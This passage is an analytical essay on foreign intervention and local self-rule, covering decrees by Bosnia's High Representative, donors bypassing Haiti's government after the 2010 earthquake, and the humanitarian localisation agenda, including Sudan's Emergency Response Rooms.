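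The defenders' best examples date from 1998 to 2000 and concern movement, money and homes. Most of Knaus and Martin's examples are later, or concern matters such as business regulation that most parliaments debate for years. Both sides can be right about the decrees they have in mind. Ashdown's point that democracy needs working institutions is a better argument for setting up a court by decree than for dismissing officials without showing them the evidence.

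Perry (2003) offered a different defence in *Bosnia, an Intellectual Raj*, arguing that the lack of protest suggested most Bosnians tacitly agreed with the decrees and dismissals. Some plainly did, such as the Sarajevo newspaper commentator who wrote after the 2000 election that it would have been great if Petritsch had won. But silence is poor evidence of consent when the official can end people's careers. In May 2002 the office suspended ten judges, a prosecutor and a deputy minister just before it made the whole judiciary reapply, and, according to Knaus and Martin, hardly anyone in the courts objected.

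### Dependence or deadlock

Bosnian politics might have stalled even without a High Representative. Under the constitution, an annex to the peace agreement, a bill needs support from both entities, and representatives of any of the three peoples can block it by claiming that it harms a vital interest. Politicians mostly seek votes from their own group, so they have little to gain from compromise. Blaming the office would require evidence that parties agree less often when they can expect a decree than they would under the same constitution with no High Representative.

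The European Union created a partial test around 2004, when it refused to accept imposed versions of the laws that Bosnia needed for closer ties. In *Less Is More*, Christian Schwarz-Schilling, the German politician who succeeded Ashdown, writes that the country's parliaments then passed a series of difficult reforms, including a streamlined military and value added tax. He inferred that the country had gone as far as it could under "international tutelage". The same parties did agree once nobody could impose these laws for them. However, they may have voted for the reforms because the Union was offering a path towards membership, or because Ashdown could still punish obstruction. The Belfer Center's *Bosnia Limits Neocolonial Rule* notes that he dismissed 60 elected politicians in one day in June 2004.

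The seven years without decrees are stronger evidence against Knaus and Martin, because local lawmaking should have recovered by 2021 if the office had been the main obstacle. Tanja Topić, who heads a German foundation's office in Banja Luka, said in European Western Balkans' *What's the future of OHR in Bosnia and Herzegovina after Schmidt leaves?* (2026) that reforms go backwards when the country's elites are left to decide, so they need "a guardian". But the powers still existed throughout those years, and parties could keep hoping that somebody would use them. A proper test would need a credible announcement that no more decrees were coming. The office recently made a weaker attempt, which OHR's *69th Report of the High Representative for Implementation of the Peace Agreement* (May 2026) describes as several months of leaving space for domestic ownership, after which leaders still held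 to their entrenched positions. A few months is a short trial, though, and the office was judging whether its own role was still necessary.

In an article carried by the EU Delegation to Bosnia and Herzegovina, Schwarz-Schilling wrote that if he had systematically used his powers to issue decrees, he might have given a false impression of progress, and nobody could have known whether the country was able to move forward without him.

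Researchers could learn more by comparing subjects on which the office has ruled out decrees with subjects on which it has not. The constitution is the same for both, so if parties propose fewer bills and reach fewer compromises where a decree remains possible, the office is probably part of the cause. If parties are equally deadlocked on both, the constitution is more likely the cause. The comparison would mislead if the office had renounced decrees only where it already expected agreement. Brčko, a small district with its own institutions, would allow the reverse comparison, since it long had a foreign supervisor with similar powers but different constitutional rules.

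Both explanations can also be true. The vetoes make it easy to block a law, and the decrees mean that the party blocking it does not have to live without it. Ending the decrees would then help only if that party minded going without the law. Republika Srpska's leaders often welcome deadlock, because a central state that cannot legislate leaves more power with the entities.

### The conflict with Republika Srpska

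In June 2023 the Republika Srpska assembly passed two laws. One would have kept the High Representative's decisions out of the entity's official gazette, and the other would have barred the entity's institutions from applying the rulings of the Constitutional Court. On 1 July Schmidt halted the enactment of both and amended the state criminal code to make defying his decisions a crime. Milorad Dodik, the entity's president, signed the laws anyway. In 2025 the state court sentenced him to a year in prison and banned him from office for six years, and the election commission revoked his mandate after he lost his appeal.

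Schmidt was protecting a domestic court, a better reason for intervening than most of those Knaus and Martin criticised. But he had written the offence himself, and Dodik called him a colonial administrator. Dodik's supporters could also point out that Schmidt was the only High Representative never confirmed by the UN Security Council. Pepic (2025) argues that nearly three decades of such interventions have eroded the legitimacy of the country's own institutions. Removing Dodik also did not change what his voters wanted. Željka Cvijanović, from his party, won a second term as the Serb member of the state Presidency in October 2026. At her inauguration she blamed imposed decisions for the disorder of the previous four years, according to 24 Chasa's *Новите членове на Президентството на Босна и Херцеговина встъпиха в длъжност*.

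The last law Schmidt imposed is easier to defend. In July 2025 he set aside central bank profits to pay for new voting technology. The finance minister, another member of Dodik's party, kept raising questions about how to apply the law, so in February 2026 Schmidt issued a binding interpretation. The election commission then received the money, according to EUpravo zato's *CEC receives funds from the Central Bank of Bosnia and Herzegovina*. Like the IMF's push for published asset declarations in Liberia, the law helps citizens judge their own politicians.

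Schmidt announced his resignation in May 2026. Daily Sabah's *International community shouldn't experiment with Bosnia* (2026) reported that Washington wanted a successor with "a far more limited set of responsibilities", while Germany, France and Britain wanted a strong office. The Steering Board could not agree on a successor and on 30 June appointed Schmidt's American deputy, Louis Crishock, as acting High Representative. In European Western Balkans' *Ćerimagić* (2026), an analyst said Crishock may use executive powers only if someone threatens earlier decisions or the peace agreement, and only with the Board's explicit support. Those limits resemble the ones Knaus and Martin asked for in 2003, except that foreign governments enforce them and Bosnian legislators have no say.

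The Board had set a deadline of 14 July to choose a successor, but Crishock was still acting High Representative when the Presidency elected in October took office. The Republika Srpska assembly had demanded that the foreign judges leave the Constitutional Court. N1's *Acting High Representative Louis Crishock urges Bosnia's leaders to tackle reforms* reports that he told the assembly's members to propose a constitutional amendment to the state parliament. That is the ordinary domestic procedure, and it requires agreement between the two entities, which Bosnian politicians have rarely reached.

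## Haiti after the 2010 earthquake: relief that bypassed the state

After the earthquake of 12 January 2010, Haiti kept its president and ministries, and no foreign official gained the power to make its laws. But foreign governments and charities arrived with far more money than the Haitian government had, and spent nearly all of it through their own organisations. Hundreds of separate outsiders ended up making many decisions that a government would normally make, though few had set out to replace it.

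The earthquake killed more than 200,000 people and caused damage worth more than a year's national income. It also killed an estimated 17 percent of civil servants and destroyed almost all the ministry buildings, according to *Haiti Reconstruction* (2011), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's auditors. The state had been weak before the earthquake. In 2002 its budget was roughly that of Cambridge, Massachusetts, a city with a hundredth of Haiti's population, according to *Haiti* (Ramachandran and Walz 2012), a study for the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank. Nongovernmental organisations (NGOs) already provided most of the country's health care and schooling.

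### Where the money went

At a conference in New York on 31 March 2010, 55 governments and multilateral institutions pledged $5.5 billion for the next two years, about $1 billion of it as debt relief. By December 2011 they had paid 53 percent of the rest, according to *International Assistance to Haiti* (2011), a report by the Office of the Special Envoy for Haiti. This UN office, headed by Bill Clinton, tracked the money. Ramachandran's *Haiti* (2012) also counts emergency relief and other pledges. It found that by then public donors had promised $12.62 billion and paid $6.04 billion, and private donors had given about $3 billion more. Of the public money, 9.5 percent went to the Haitian government through its own systems, and 0.6 percent went to Haitian NGOs and businesses.

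The government's share of aid was smallest in the emergency phase. HaitiLibre's *99% of relief funding circumventing Haitian public institutions* (2011) gives the envoy's breakdown of $2.43 billion in relief. Donors' own civil and military agencies received 34 percent, UN agencies and international NGOs received 28 percent for projects in the UN's appeals, and other international NGOs and contractors received 26 percent. The government received 1 percent, or about $24 million. It directly received 12 percent of the $4.06 billion in longer-term recovery aid. Ramachandran and Walz put its recovery share at 15 to 21 percent, depending on what one counts. The United States gave the government none of its relief money and 1 percent of its recovery money.

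The 1 percent figure slightly exaggerates how much donors bypassed the government, because some foreign spending paid for work that no Haitian agency could have done. The US military, for example, repaired and ran the runway at the capital's airport. But if we leave out everything donors spent through their own agencies, the government's share of relief rises only to about 1.5 percent.

Donors often said they feared official corruption, which may explain why they avoided ministries but not why they avoided Haitian charities. The UN's first appeal for funds included no Haitian NGOs. Later versions included ten, which together asked for $5.4 million, or 0.4 percent of the total. Two of the ten received a combined $0.8 million. Small charities may have struggled to meet donors' accounting rules, but that is a reason to help them with their accounts.

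The donors' priorities also differed from the government's. Donors pledged $737 million more for transport than the government had requested, but only a fifth of what it wanted for strengthening democratic institutions. Most paid for temporary houses but set aside nothing to clear rubble from the sites. Global Issues' *Haiti* (2011) reported that a year after the earthquake, contractors had cleared 5 percent of the rubble and built 15 percent of the houses.

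### The recovery commission

Haiti's government created the Interim Haiti Recovery Commission in April 2010 to prevent this kind of mismatch. Clinton and the Haitian prime minister, Jean-Max Bellerive, co-chaired the commission, which had an 18-month mandate. At least half the board had to be Haitian. A donor got a vote by pledging $100 million over two years or $200 million in debt relief, and each new foreign member meant adding a Haitian one, according to Haiti Support Group's *Reconstruction commission members announced*. Haitian and foreign NGOs had representatives on the board but no vote.

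Equal votes gave Haitians only limited control because the commission reviewed and approved projects but did not pay for them. Donors proposed projects and kept the money until the commission approved them. The board could reject a project, but it could not make anyone fund one it wanted. A linked trust fund was supposed to pay for what donors neglected. By the end of September 2011, the fund's partners (the World Bank, the Inter-American Development Bank and the UN) had spent 15 percent of the $267 million they held, according to *IHRC Mandate Ends* by the Center for Economic and Policy Research (CEPR), a Washington think tank and persistent critic of the relief effort. The Haitian government had asked for nearly as much money for clearing debris as for agriculture, but the commission approved about seven times more for agriculture. GAO attributed such gaps partly to the government's unclear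 priorities.

On 14 December 2010 the Haitian members protested in a letter to the two chairmen, which The Real News Network (2010) published in translation. They felt "completely disconnected" from the commission's work. They usually heard from its staff the day before a board meeting, and often received projects only as summary tables. They did not know the names of the commission's consultants, and at a meeting in New York several of them had not been given a place at the table. They wrote that their role in practice was to endorse what the director and the executive committee had decided. They also feared that approving projects one at a time would produce a mismatched collection that could not rebuild the country, even if some were useful.

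The papers may have been late simply because the commission was short of staff. In January 2011 it had filled only 12 of its 34 priority posts, so it would probably have been late with everyone's papers. The shortage does not explain the missing places at the table, or why the director ignored an invitation to discuss how he and the Haitian members should work together.

In April 2011 a group of Haitian social organisations asked for the commission to be abolished, arguing that its 12 Haitian members had no real links with the sectors they were supposed to represent, according to Canada-Haiti's *Haitian Social Organizations Demand Dissolution of Reconstruction Commission* (2011). Parliament had authorised the commission shortly before most legislators' terms ended, and NewsOne's *Clinton-Led Reconstruction Commission Starts Up in Haiti* then described parliament as having "essentially dissolved".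 For much of its first year, the commission therefore answered to an executive that no working legislature could question. Better-informed Haitian members would have improved the commission but would not have solved this problem.

### What relief achieved, and the cholera epidemic

Foreign relief helped feed more than four million people in the first year and vaccinated about a million displaced people in the first six months. It probably saved thousands of lives. It was less successful at providing housing. The population of the camps fell by 77 percent in two years, according to *Haiti Moving Forward Step by Step* (2012), a fact sheet from MINUSTAH, the UN peacekeeping mission. But CEPR's *Haiti by the Numbers, Three Years Later* attributes only a quarter of departures to relocation programmes. Agencies had built 5,911 new houses and 110,964 temporary shelters, and 23 percent of the shelters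 went to people from the camps.

Some of the help competed with Haitian services. Paul Farmer, an American doctor who had worked in Haiti for decades and was Clinton's deputy at the UN office, described organisations that set up expensive temporary clinics while public hospitals could not pay their doctors and nurses. BBC News' *Haiti quake* quotes him saying that well-meaning groups had usually sidelined public institutions "inadvertently".

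The peacekeepers did the worst damage. In October 2010 cholera broke out along the Artibonite river, in a country with no confirmed record of the disease in the previous century. Peacekeepers had recently arrived from Nepal, where cholera was circulating, and sewage from their camp had entered a tributary. By January 2013 the health ministry had counted more than 7,900 deaths, and the true number was probably higher.

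The UN avoided admitting responsibility for years. In February 2013 it rejected victims' claim for compensation as "not receivable" under its legal immunity. It had agreed with Haiti to set up a commission to hear claims against the mission, but never did. An American court later dismissed the victims' lawsuit because of the same immunity. In August 2016 a spokesman acknowledged the UN's involvement in the outbreak, and that December Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon apologised to Haitians, just over six years after the first cases.

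The epidemic mainly illustrates what it means for an outsider not to be answerable to a community. It is weak evidence about whether relief should go through ministries, because the peacekeeping mission had been in Haiti since 2004, before the earthquake. Bad sanitation at a Haitian army camp could have caused the same outbreak, but the victims could at least have gone to court and voted against the government. Those remedies might have achieved little, since Haitian courts are slow and often corrupt, but the victims had neither remedy against the UN.

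### The critique of saviorism

Haiti's experience matches much of what critics mean by *saviorism*, help that casts the outsider as rescuer and the people helped as passive. But Haitians were active rescuers even in the first week. International search teams pulled about 130 people alive from the rubble, while Haitians dug out far more of their neighbours, often with hand tools.

Two short texts contain most of the critique. In April 1968 Ivan Illich, an Austrian-born priest and social critic, gave a speech in Mexico, *To Hell with Good Intentions*, to American students who planned to spend the summer volunteering in villages there. He told them to come to study or to climb the mountains, but not to help. Teju Cole, a Nigerian-American novelist, published *The White-Savior Industrial Complex* in *The Atlantic* in 2012, after a very popular American film urged viewers to help catch the Ugandan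 rebel leader Joseph Kony. Both writers criticize helpers for their ignorance, their self-image and their displacement of local people, without separating the three complaints.

Illich thought that the students could not talk to the villagers they meant to help and would not know when they had failed. Cole complained that the people who wanted Kony captured ignored the politics that had produced him and the Ugandans already working on the problem. Haiti offers plenty of similar evidence. Ramachandran and Walz learned on a visit that some senior NGO staff had stayed only a few weeks, and that their replacements often knew little about the country and spoke neither Creole nor French (quoted in CEPR 2012). This complaint would not apply to a competent helper. An agency that had studied Haiti thoroughly would have known that ground had to be cleared before houses could be built.

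The complaint about self-image concerns what helpers get out of helping. Illich called the students salesmen for the American middle-class way of life, whatever they believed they were doing. Cole described the savior's reward as "a big emotional experience that validates privilege". He used Haiti as an example, writing that it feels good to send ten dollars after an earthquake to a country whose economy one's own has spent years helping to ruin. (The American Red Cross had raised $32 million in ten-dollar text messages, and Cole admitted that he often gave to such appeals himself.)

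Helpers' bad motives matter mainly when they change what the helpers do. A charity that depends on emotive photographs, for example, may find it easier to raise money for houses than for removing rubble, a problem a selfless helper would not have. But Cole's point about the donors' own conduct does not depend on the helpers' motives. After a coup in 1991, the United States imposed an embargo that kept out seeds and fertiliser, and Haiti's output fell by a fifth between 1992 and 1993. Americans would have had a duty to adopt a better policy towards Haiti even if every relief worker had been selfless, but that is no reason to withhold relief.

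The complaint about displacement holds under both assumptions, and competence can make it stronger. An excellent foreign clinic gives patients less reason to use the public hospital next door, and if the clinic also pays well, the hospital's nurses have less reason to stay. Part of this complaint is still a prediction about results, which could be wrong, since a careful helper might train more nurses than it hired. The rest is a claim about standing. Cole wrote that people being helped ought to be consulted about matters that concern them, and he did not make this depend on whether doing so would improve the help.

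Illich came closer to a practical test when he said that if the students insisted on working with the poor, they should work among those "who can tell you to go to hell". Haiti's government could hardly refuse NGOs when it did not know which ones were there. Its planning ministry listed 343, while outside estimates of the number in the country ran as high as 20,000.

Illich was speaking to students on summer projects, and no one would have died if they had stayed home. His advice applies much less to a surgical team in Port-au-Prince in January 2010. Both writers also say more about why Americans should doubt themselves than about what the people they might help would prefer, and many Haitians evidently wanted the clinics.

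### Whether bypassing weakens a government

Farmer warned that sending 99 percent of relief around public institutions would make recovery almost impossible, because recovery needs a government to lead it. UN News' *Give aid directly to Haitian institutions to build back better* (2011) reports that his office recommended channelling money through those institutions to strengthen them. Ramachandran and Walz describe how bypassing the state might do harm. NGOs offered almost a third of all formal jobs, usually among the best paid, and drew talented people out of government offices. Haitians called the group this created the *klas ONG*, or NGO class. Ministers also had little reason to spend scarce money on clinics that foreigners would run anyway.

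The Haitian evidence cannot show how much of the state's weakness came from donors bypassing it. Donors bypassed the government because it was weak, so the two would occur together even if bypassing did no harm. Foreign governments had also repeatedly cut off aid to punish Haitian rulers, which would have damaged the ministries on its own.

Angus Deaton, a Princeton economist who later won the Nobel prize, worried about giving aid to governments instead of bypassing them. In *The Great Escape* (2013) he argued that a government funded by taxes needs its citizens' cooperation, so they can demand services and a say in return. A government that gets most of its money from abroad has to satisfy donors instead, and can more easily neglect its citizens. Large amounts of aid may therefore damage the institutions that poor countries most need. Deaton did, however, credit foreign-funded health campaigns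 with saving many lives.

On this argument, Farmer's remedy could have made things worse. In 2010 official aid to Haiti was four times the government's domestic revenue. If donors had paid it all into the treasury, ministers would have depended on foreigners for most of their budget. Under François Duvalier, whose regime murdered thousands of people, foreign assistance had already equalled 70 percent of the treasury's revenue by 1970. President Kennedy had earlier stopped American aid in protest, but Duvalier stayed in power, so losing foreign money did not make him answer to Haitians either.

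Deaton's argument does not clearly favour bypassing the state. Citizens who get their schools and clinics from foreign charities have less reason to demand them from their government, and voters may not punish a minister who provides neither at the next election. The better course may be to fund public services in amounts that the legislature can track, while domestic taxes cover a meaningful part of the cost. Donors did not try this in Haiti. They gave the government $67.9 million in budget support in 2011, less than the $93.6 million it had received in the year before the earthquake.

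Bypassing a government might also weaken it by making people think less of it. Simone Dietrich and Matthew Winters tested this in *Foreign Aid and Government Legitimacy* (2015), a survey experiment in India. They told randomly selected respondents that foreign donors had funded an HIV/AIDS programme, and found little sign that this lowered respondents' opinion of their own government. In a similar experiment with Minhaj Mahmud, published in 2018, they told some respondents to a nationwide survey in Bangladesh that the United States had paid for certain health services. Those respondents thought slightly better of the United States and had more confidence in their local authorities, perhaps because they gave officials credit for attracting the money.

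These results are good evidence against the idea that foreign branding on a clinic automatically makes citizens think less of their government. But the experiments measured people's opinions just after they learned one fact, and neither country depended on aid nearly as much as Haiti did. A government can also lose its staff even if citizens still think well of it.

In *Aid Crowd-Out* (2020), Erika Deserranno, Aisha Nansamba and Nancy Qian studied the loss of government health workers to NGOs, using an experiment in Uganda that randomly chose which villages an NGO would enter with its own community health workers. The government's village health workers were mostly unpaid, while the NGO's could earn money by selling health products. In villages without a government worker, the NGO's arrival improved access to care. In villages that already had one, the NGO often recruited that person, households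 became less likely to receive care, and more infants died.

Because the NGO's villages were chosen at random, the difference between them and the other villages is unlikely to reflect some earlier weakness. The comparison between villages with and without a government worker is less secure, since those workers were not assigned at random and the villages may differ in other ways. The programme's average effect can also be good even if some villages lose. Martina Björkman Nyqvist and her colleagues (2019) found that deaths of children under five fell by 27 percent over three years in a trial of community health promoters in 214 Ugandan villages. An NGO that looked only at its average results might never notice the villages it had made worse.

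The Ugandan results suggest that the harm depends on whether there was a local service to displace, though they do not show that a whole ministry would suffer as a village does. In Haiti, this varied from office to office. Oxfam thought the national water and sanitation authority, parts of the health and agriculture ministries and many mayors were able to lead the recovery, so donors could have worked through them without trusting the whole government.

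### Urgent rescue

Most donors would reply that Haiti hardly had a state to work through in January 2010. Sophie De Caen of the UN Development Programme told BBC News that the loss of so many civil servants had left the government very weak. No Haitian-led plan for relief existed, and people under collapsed buildings could not wait for one. The government itself had appealed for foreign help.

This reply seems right for the first weeks. Saving thousands of lives would matter more than a community's standing to decide for itself, and that standing also matters less than usual in such an emergency. If the ministry cannot decide who will treat the injured tonight, a surgeon who operates without asking it hardly takes a decision away from anyone. Rescuers can also usually assume that a person under the rubble wants to be rescued, whereas nobody can assume they know if a town would rather have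 a road or a housing estate.

Urgency justifies much less once the immediate danger has passed. It explains why foreign doctors opened clinics in January, but not why recovery commission members were still receiving projects a day before meetings in December, or why the United States gave the Haitian government only 1 percent of its recovery money. By 2012 the Haitian authorities were leading the response to Hurricanes Isaac and Sandy, which De Caen called a major success. Yet almost twelve years after the earthquake, a review on CEPR's website found that only 3 percent of USAID's spending on Haiti since the earthquake had gone directly to Haitian organisations. By then donors had agreed an international target of 25 percent for humanitarian funding to local and national responders.

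Outsiders can also prolong an emergency by the way they respond to it. Suppose a foreign clinic opens in the first week and hires 20 nurses from a public hospital at three times their pay. A year later the hospital cannot reopen its wards, and the clinic's founders can truthfully say it would be dangerous to leave. They had good reason to come, but they helped create the shortage that now justifies their staying. They could have avoided much of it by treating patients inside the hospital, paying its nurses through the hospital's payroll, and agreeing on a handover date with the ministry.

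## The localisation agenda and Sudan's Emergency Response Rooms

In 2016, six years after donors bypassed Haiti's government, many of the world's largest donors and aid agencies promised to send at least 25 percent of humanitarian money to local and national actors "as directly as possible". They made the promise in the *Grand Bargain*, an agreement that came out of that year's World Humanitarian Summit. The promise is part of *localisation*, a wider reform programme to move humanitarian money and decisions to organisations and authorities of the affected country.

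The Grand Bargain defines *local and national actors* as the affected country's state authorities and those non-state relief bodies that are headquartered there and not affiliated with an international NGO. A ministry in the capital counts, and so does a charity whose office is two days' drive from the people it feeds, whether or not either is answerable to those people.

### Direct and indirect funding

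Suppose the German government gives $100 to a Somali charity. That is *direct* funding. If it gives the $100 to UNICEF, the UN children's agency, and UNICEF passes $60 on to the charity, the $60 is *indirect* funding and still counts towards the target. If UNICEF sends the $60 through an international NGO first, the money passes through two intermediaries and no longer counts.

Country-based pooled funds blur these categories. Each fund pools donors' money for one crisis and is managed by OCHA, the UN's humanitarian coordination office. The UN's humanitarian coordinator in the country decides who gets the money, on the advice of a board of 10 to 20 people that includes local representatives, according to InterAction's *UN Humanitarian Funding Mechanisms* (2026). People in the aid world usually call a grant from such a fund to a Somali charity "direct", but the Grand Bargain's rules make it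 indirect because OCHA is an intermediary between the donor and the charity. If an international NGO receives the grant and passes part of it on to the charity, that part strictly does not count at all.

### How much money arrives

Until recently, nobody could say with much confidence how far donors were from the target, because UN agencies and international NGOs published little about the money they passed on. In *The state of international humanitarian funding to local and national actors*, a study for the London think tank ODI Global, Pearson and Rieger (2026) added partner records from four UN agencies for 2022 to 2024, along with Red Cross data and sub-grant records from OCHA's funds. The new data let them follow 61 percent of the money given in 2024 beyond its first recipient, compared with about a fifth using older methods.

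Local and national actors received 9.5 percent of international humanitarian funding in 2024, or about $3.6 billion, down from 10.8 percent in 2023. Only 3.8 percent reached them directly. Between 2022 and 2024, their share stayed below the 25 percent target in every crisis with a UN response plan. In Yemen they received about 20 percent, mostly because Saudi Arabia reported giving more than $1 billion to ministries of the Yemeni government, which is one side in a civil war. Money that a government gives to an ally therefore counts towards the target in the same way as a grant to a village clinic.

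The data still have large gaps. A group of international NGOs said they had passed on $717 million in 2024, but only $14 million of that appears in OCHA's tracking database. The World Food Programme (WFP) claimed about $1.8 billion, while public records show $261 million. WFP's figure is higher partly because it includes the food and cash that its partners hand out. But accepting both claims in full raises the 2024 share only to about 15 percent, so missing data cannot explain most of the shortfall.

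The pooled funds did much better, giving 46 percent of their money to local and national actors in 2025, up from 18 percent in 2016. Counting sub-grants, the share was 55 percent, or $506 million. Six funds gave more than 70 percent, while Sudan's gave 4 percent. Country funds typically make up only 3 to 6 percent of humanitarian spending in a crisis, according to InterAction. They had also been shrinking since 2022, which makes the rise in the percentage look more impressive than the rise in dollars.

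### The American $2 billion

In December 2025 the United States pledged $2 billion to OCHA's pooled funds, about twice what all donors together had paid into the country funds that year. Recipients had to spend it within six months. Pearson and Rieger report that by mid-April 2026 the share of country-fund money going to local and national actors had dropped from 55 to 19 percent, while the UN agencies' share had risen from 5 to 52 percent. The 55 percent includes sub-grants. Counting only grants made directly by the funds, the earlier share was 46 percent, and the fall is still more than half. Devex's *State channeling much of aid via UN Office for Coordination* (2026) put local organisations' expected share of the American money at 13 percent across 14 countries.

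Usher (2026) reports in *Cash-strapped UN agencies receive lion’s share of humanitarian pooled funds* that the amount of direct funding to local and national NGOs "plummeted", not just their share of a larger total. Kakisingi (2026), who heads a national NGO network, writes in *Congolese humanitarians demand fair share of OCHA pooled funds* that direct funding collapsed in the Democratic Republic of Congo, and wants at least 40 percent of that country's fund to go to local actors as direct grants.

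The deadline seems to have caused much of the harm, since few local organisations had already passed OCHA's checks. ICVA and InterAction's *OCHA US Reserve Allocation Member Survey* (2026) drew 104 responses from 72 organisations, and 70 percent of those who rated the fairness and transparency of the decisions called them poor or very poor. Some of these ratings may reflect the disappointment of unsuccessful applicants. But some international NGOs also said they had dropped their usual local partners because OCHA discouraged sub-grants, which is harder to dismiss. Several respondents said that six months left too little time to consult the people they were helping.

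The UN's first answer is that the money worked. Its relief chief, Tom Fletcher, told UN News (2026) that it had helped agencies reach 14.4 million people in four months. Six of the 18 crises had started the year with no pooled funding. This is a serious defence of moving fast, though it doesn't show how many people local organisations would have reached with the same sum and a year to spend it. Alice Armanni Sequi, who runs the country funds, acknowledged the shift towards UN agencies but denied that OCHA had changed course. She expects local actors to have a larger role in a second American payment of $1.8 billion, according to Usher (2026) in *OCHA responds to critics. ‘No u-turn on localisation’*.

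Even if that happens, the donor will have set much of the agenda. HR Voices' *More Lives Saved for Fewer Taxpayer Dollars* reproduces the American announcement, under which agreements for each country are to "ensure alignment with American interests and priorities". A Congolese charity that wins a grant on those terms will be carrying out priorities that Congolese people did not choose.

### Cheaper, better informed, or entitled

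Advocates of localisation tend to make three arguments without separating them: local organisations cost less, they know more, and the decisions are theirs to make. The first two are versions of the instrumental claim, and a foreign agency could largely answer them by cutting its salaries and hiring people who know the place.

Save the Children seems to hold a version of the third argument, which is about standing. Its *Step toward locally led humanitarian action* presents the charity's gradual withdrawal from OCHA's country funds, starting in January 2026, as a matter of principle and not merely of efficiency. But the principle it describes is largely that local organisations understand the context and stay when others leave, which is again about who does the job better.

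The third argument leaves open who is entitled to decide. A charity board in the capital has no better claim than a UN agency to choose a village's priorities, unless the villagers appointed the board or can remove it. A charity that answers only to its donors is also an outside problem-solver, even though it is based in the country. Angela Umoru-David, a Nigerian practitioner, argues in allAfrica's *Beyond Shifting Power* (2026) that donors who fund local bodies but still dictate what the money is for have only redesigned a failed system. She adds that local professionals must also let communities speak for themselves.

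### How the Share Trust arrived at 32 percent

The cost argument for localisation has the most precise number behind it. *Passing the Buck* (Cabot Venton, Kuloba Warria and colleagues, 2022), a study for a social enterprise called the Share Trust, estimated that local intermediaries could deliver aid 32 percent more cheaply than international ones. The study used "local intermediaries" to mean large national organisations, or coalitions, that pass money on to smaller groups.

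They modelled moving $13.5 billion to local intermediaries, a quarter of the $54 billion in development and relief aid that UN agencies and international NGOs received in 2018. They estimated that UN agencies spent 67 percent of their money on salaries. They had no figure for international NGOs, so they used 30 percent, an average across other kinds of donor and agency. On these assumptions, international staff earned about $18 billion a year, and a quarter of that was $4.5 billion.

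They then divided that pay by 3.7, to allow for lower living costs and the end of relocation benefits, which left $1.2 billion and saved $3.3 billion. Some salaries also appear in overheads, so they reduced the saving by a fifth, to about $2.6 billion, to avoid double counting. Their total saving was $4.3 billion, or 32 percent of $13.5 billion, so roughly $1.7 billion must come from overheads.

The model gives local organisations the same overhead rate that international NGOs charge, about 18 percent after exclusions, rather than the 10 percent that most would normally get, so the saving does not depend on underfunding them.

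The model's weakest number is the 67 percent figure for salaries. It comes from nine UN bodies and excludes WFP, which spends much of its budget on food and cash. If UN agencies spent only 30 percent on salaries, the same method would give a saving of about 22 percent. The model also assumes that local intermediaries would get as much done for each job they took over. Cabot Venton and colleagues describe their results as orders of magnitude and treat the cost of building local capacity separately.

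Later Share Trust studies used the budgets of actual projects and found smaller savings. The figure for Ukraine was 15.5 percent, based on a sample of 30 percent of one fund's budgets (Merrick, *Ukraine recovery could gain $256M from localizing aid, study finds*, 2024). It was 18.9 percent for Nigeria (The Share Trust, *Passing the Buck*, 2024) and 13.6 percent for a fund in the Middle East (The Share Trust, *Passing the Buck, Economics of Localizing Aid*, 2024). The average across four such studies is 17 percent (Devex, *There is a clear financial case for localizing aid*).

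That is about half the original estimate and probably more accurate. But it covers only costs, and a clinic that costs 17 percent less may treat more patients or fewer. Some of the saving may also come from donors underfunding overheads, since local organisations that receive sub-grants from OCHA's funds often get less than the 7 percent that OCHA's policy allows.

### Capacity, scale, neutrality and elites

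Donors who hesitate to fund local organisations usually cite capacity first. They want audits, baseline surveys and measurable indicators, and many local organisations have nobody to produce them. Jha (2026), in *Localisation in words, centralisation in practice*, replies that the humanitarian system was built for other organisations. Its coordination meetings and forms require fluent English and familiarity with jargon, which don't help with practical work such as digging latrines. Jha is right about the jargon but not about the audits, because a community also has an interest in knowing where its money went. Donors could address most of the capacity concern by setting lighter requirements for a $20,000 grant than for a $2 million one.

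Even sympathetic donors struggle with scale. A foreign ministry with six people on its Sudan desk cannot manage 400 small contracts. This is the best argument for intermediaries, and Cabot Venton and colleagues want local ones for this reason. The pooled funds have the same difficulty. Across the countries with usable data, the top ten recipients in each country received 67 percent of the money that went directly to local and national actors in 2025. Somalia's fund managed 61 local partners, so a wider spread is possible. But foreign agencies there have often relied on local organisations because the work was too dangerous for their own staff, which is a poor model of respect for self-rule.

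Another objection to funding local groups is that relief should be neutral, meaning it should not favour a side in a war. Local staff have relatives and sometimes enemies in the fighting. In Sudan the authorities have co-opted some national NGOs, and visible foreign funding can put others in danger. But outsiders also have their own interests. The United Arab Emirates may give a reported $500 million to Sudan's pooled fund, and Sudan's army accuses the Emirates of arming the other side, which they deny. Neutrality is a stronger objection to funding a government at war than to funding a soup kitchen.

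The objection about elites is harder to answer because it applies to the third argument as well as the other two. Jha describes a new "local elite" of urban, English-speaking NGOs that know how to find donors, while rural groups are left out. International agencies are an elite too, but that only shows that the old arrangement was no better. Cabot Venton and colleagues want local intermediaries to represent their members democratically and be open about money, but the 25 percent target requires neither.

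### Sudan's Emergency Response Rooms

In April 2023 war broke out between Sudan's army and the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group. Many foreign agencies evacuated their staff from Khartoum. Residents set up Emergency Response Rooms in the city's neighbourhoods. Some of them had organised together during the protests that brought down Omar al-Bashir in 2019. The residents could also draw on *nafeer*, a Sudanese tradition of turning out to help one's neighbours.

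A room is a group of neighbourhood volunteers. Practice varies, but typically they work out with residents what is most urgent, write a short plan with a budget, and send it to a state-level room, which shares out the available grants. Much of the money moves through a bank's mobile app, and the volunteers account for it with receipts, photographs and brief reports. These records can show that a kitchen bought the lentils it had planned to buy, but they would not satisfy an auditor who wanted three competing quotes. In a besieged district, there may be only one trader to ask. Residents can also check the work in a way an auditor can't, because they eat the food and know the cook.

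More than 20,000 volunteers in Sudan's Emergency Response Rooms have kept kitchens, health centres, water systems and evacuation routes going across thirteen states, often where foreign agencies could not work, according to allAfrica's *Who Speaks for Sudan's Emergency Response Rooms?* (2026). About 140 of them have been killed. The rooms have given millions of people some help, though nobody has a reliable estimate of how many would otherwise have died.

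The rooms come much closer to a community solving its own problem than anything in a pooled fund, but they changed as money arrived. In November 2023 they set up a Localisation Coordination Council, partly so that donors would have a single body to recognise and fund. Musab Alshafie Mohamed, who interviewed fifteen volunteers and aid workers for a dissertation, found that the council's charter gives Khartoum seven seats and every other state one. If all 18 states took their seats, Khartoum would have 7 of the 24 votes, and Darfur's five states, where some of the worst suffering has been, would have 5. Women's Response Rooms, which offer women and girls health care and safe places, have received about 5 percent of the money but have no seat.

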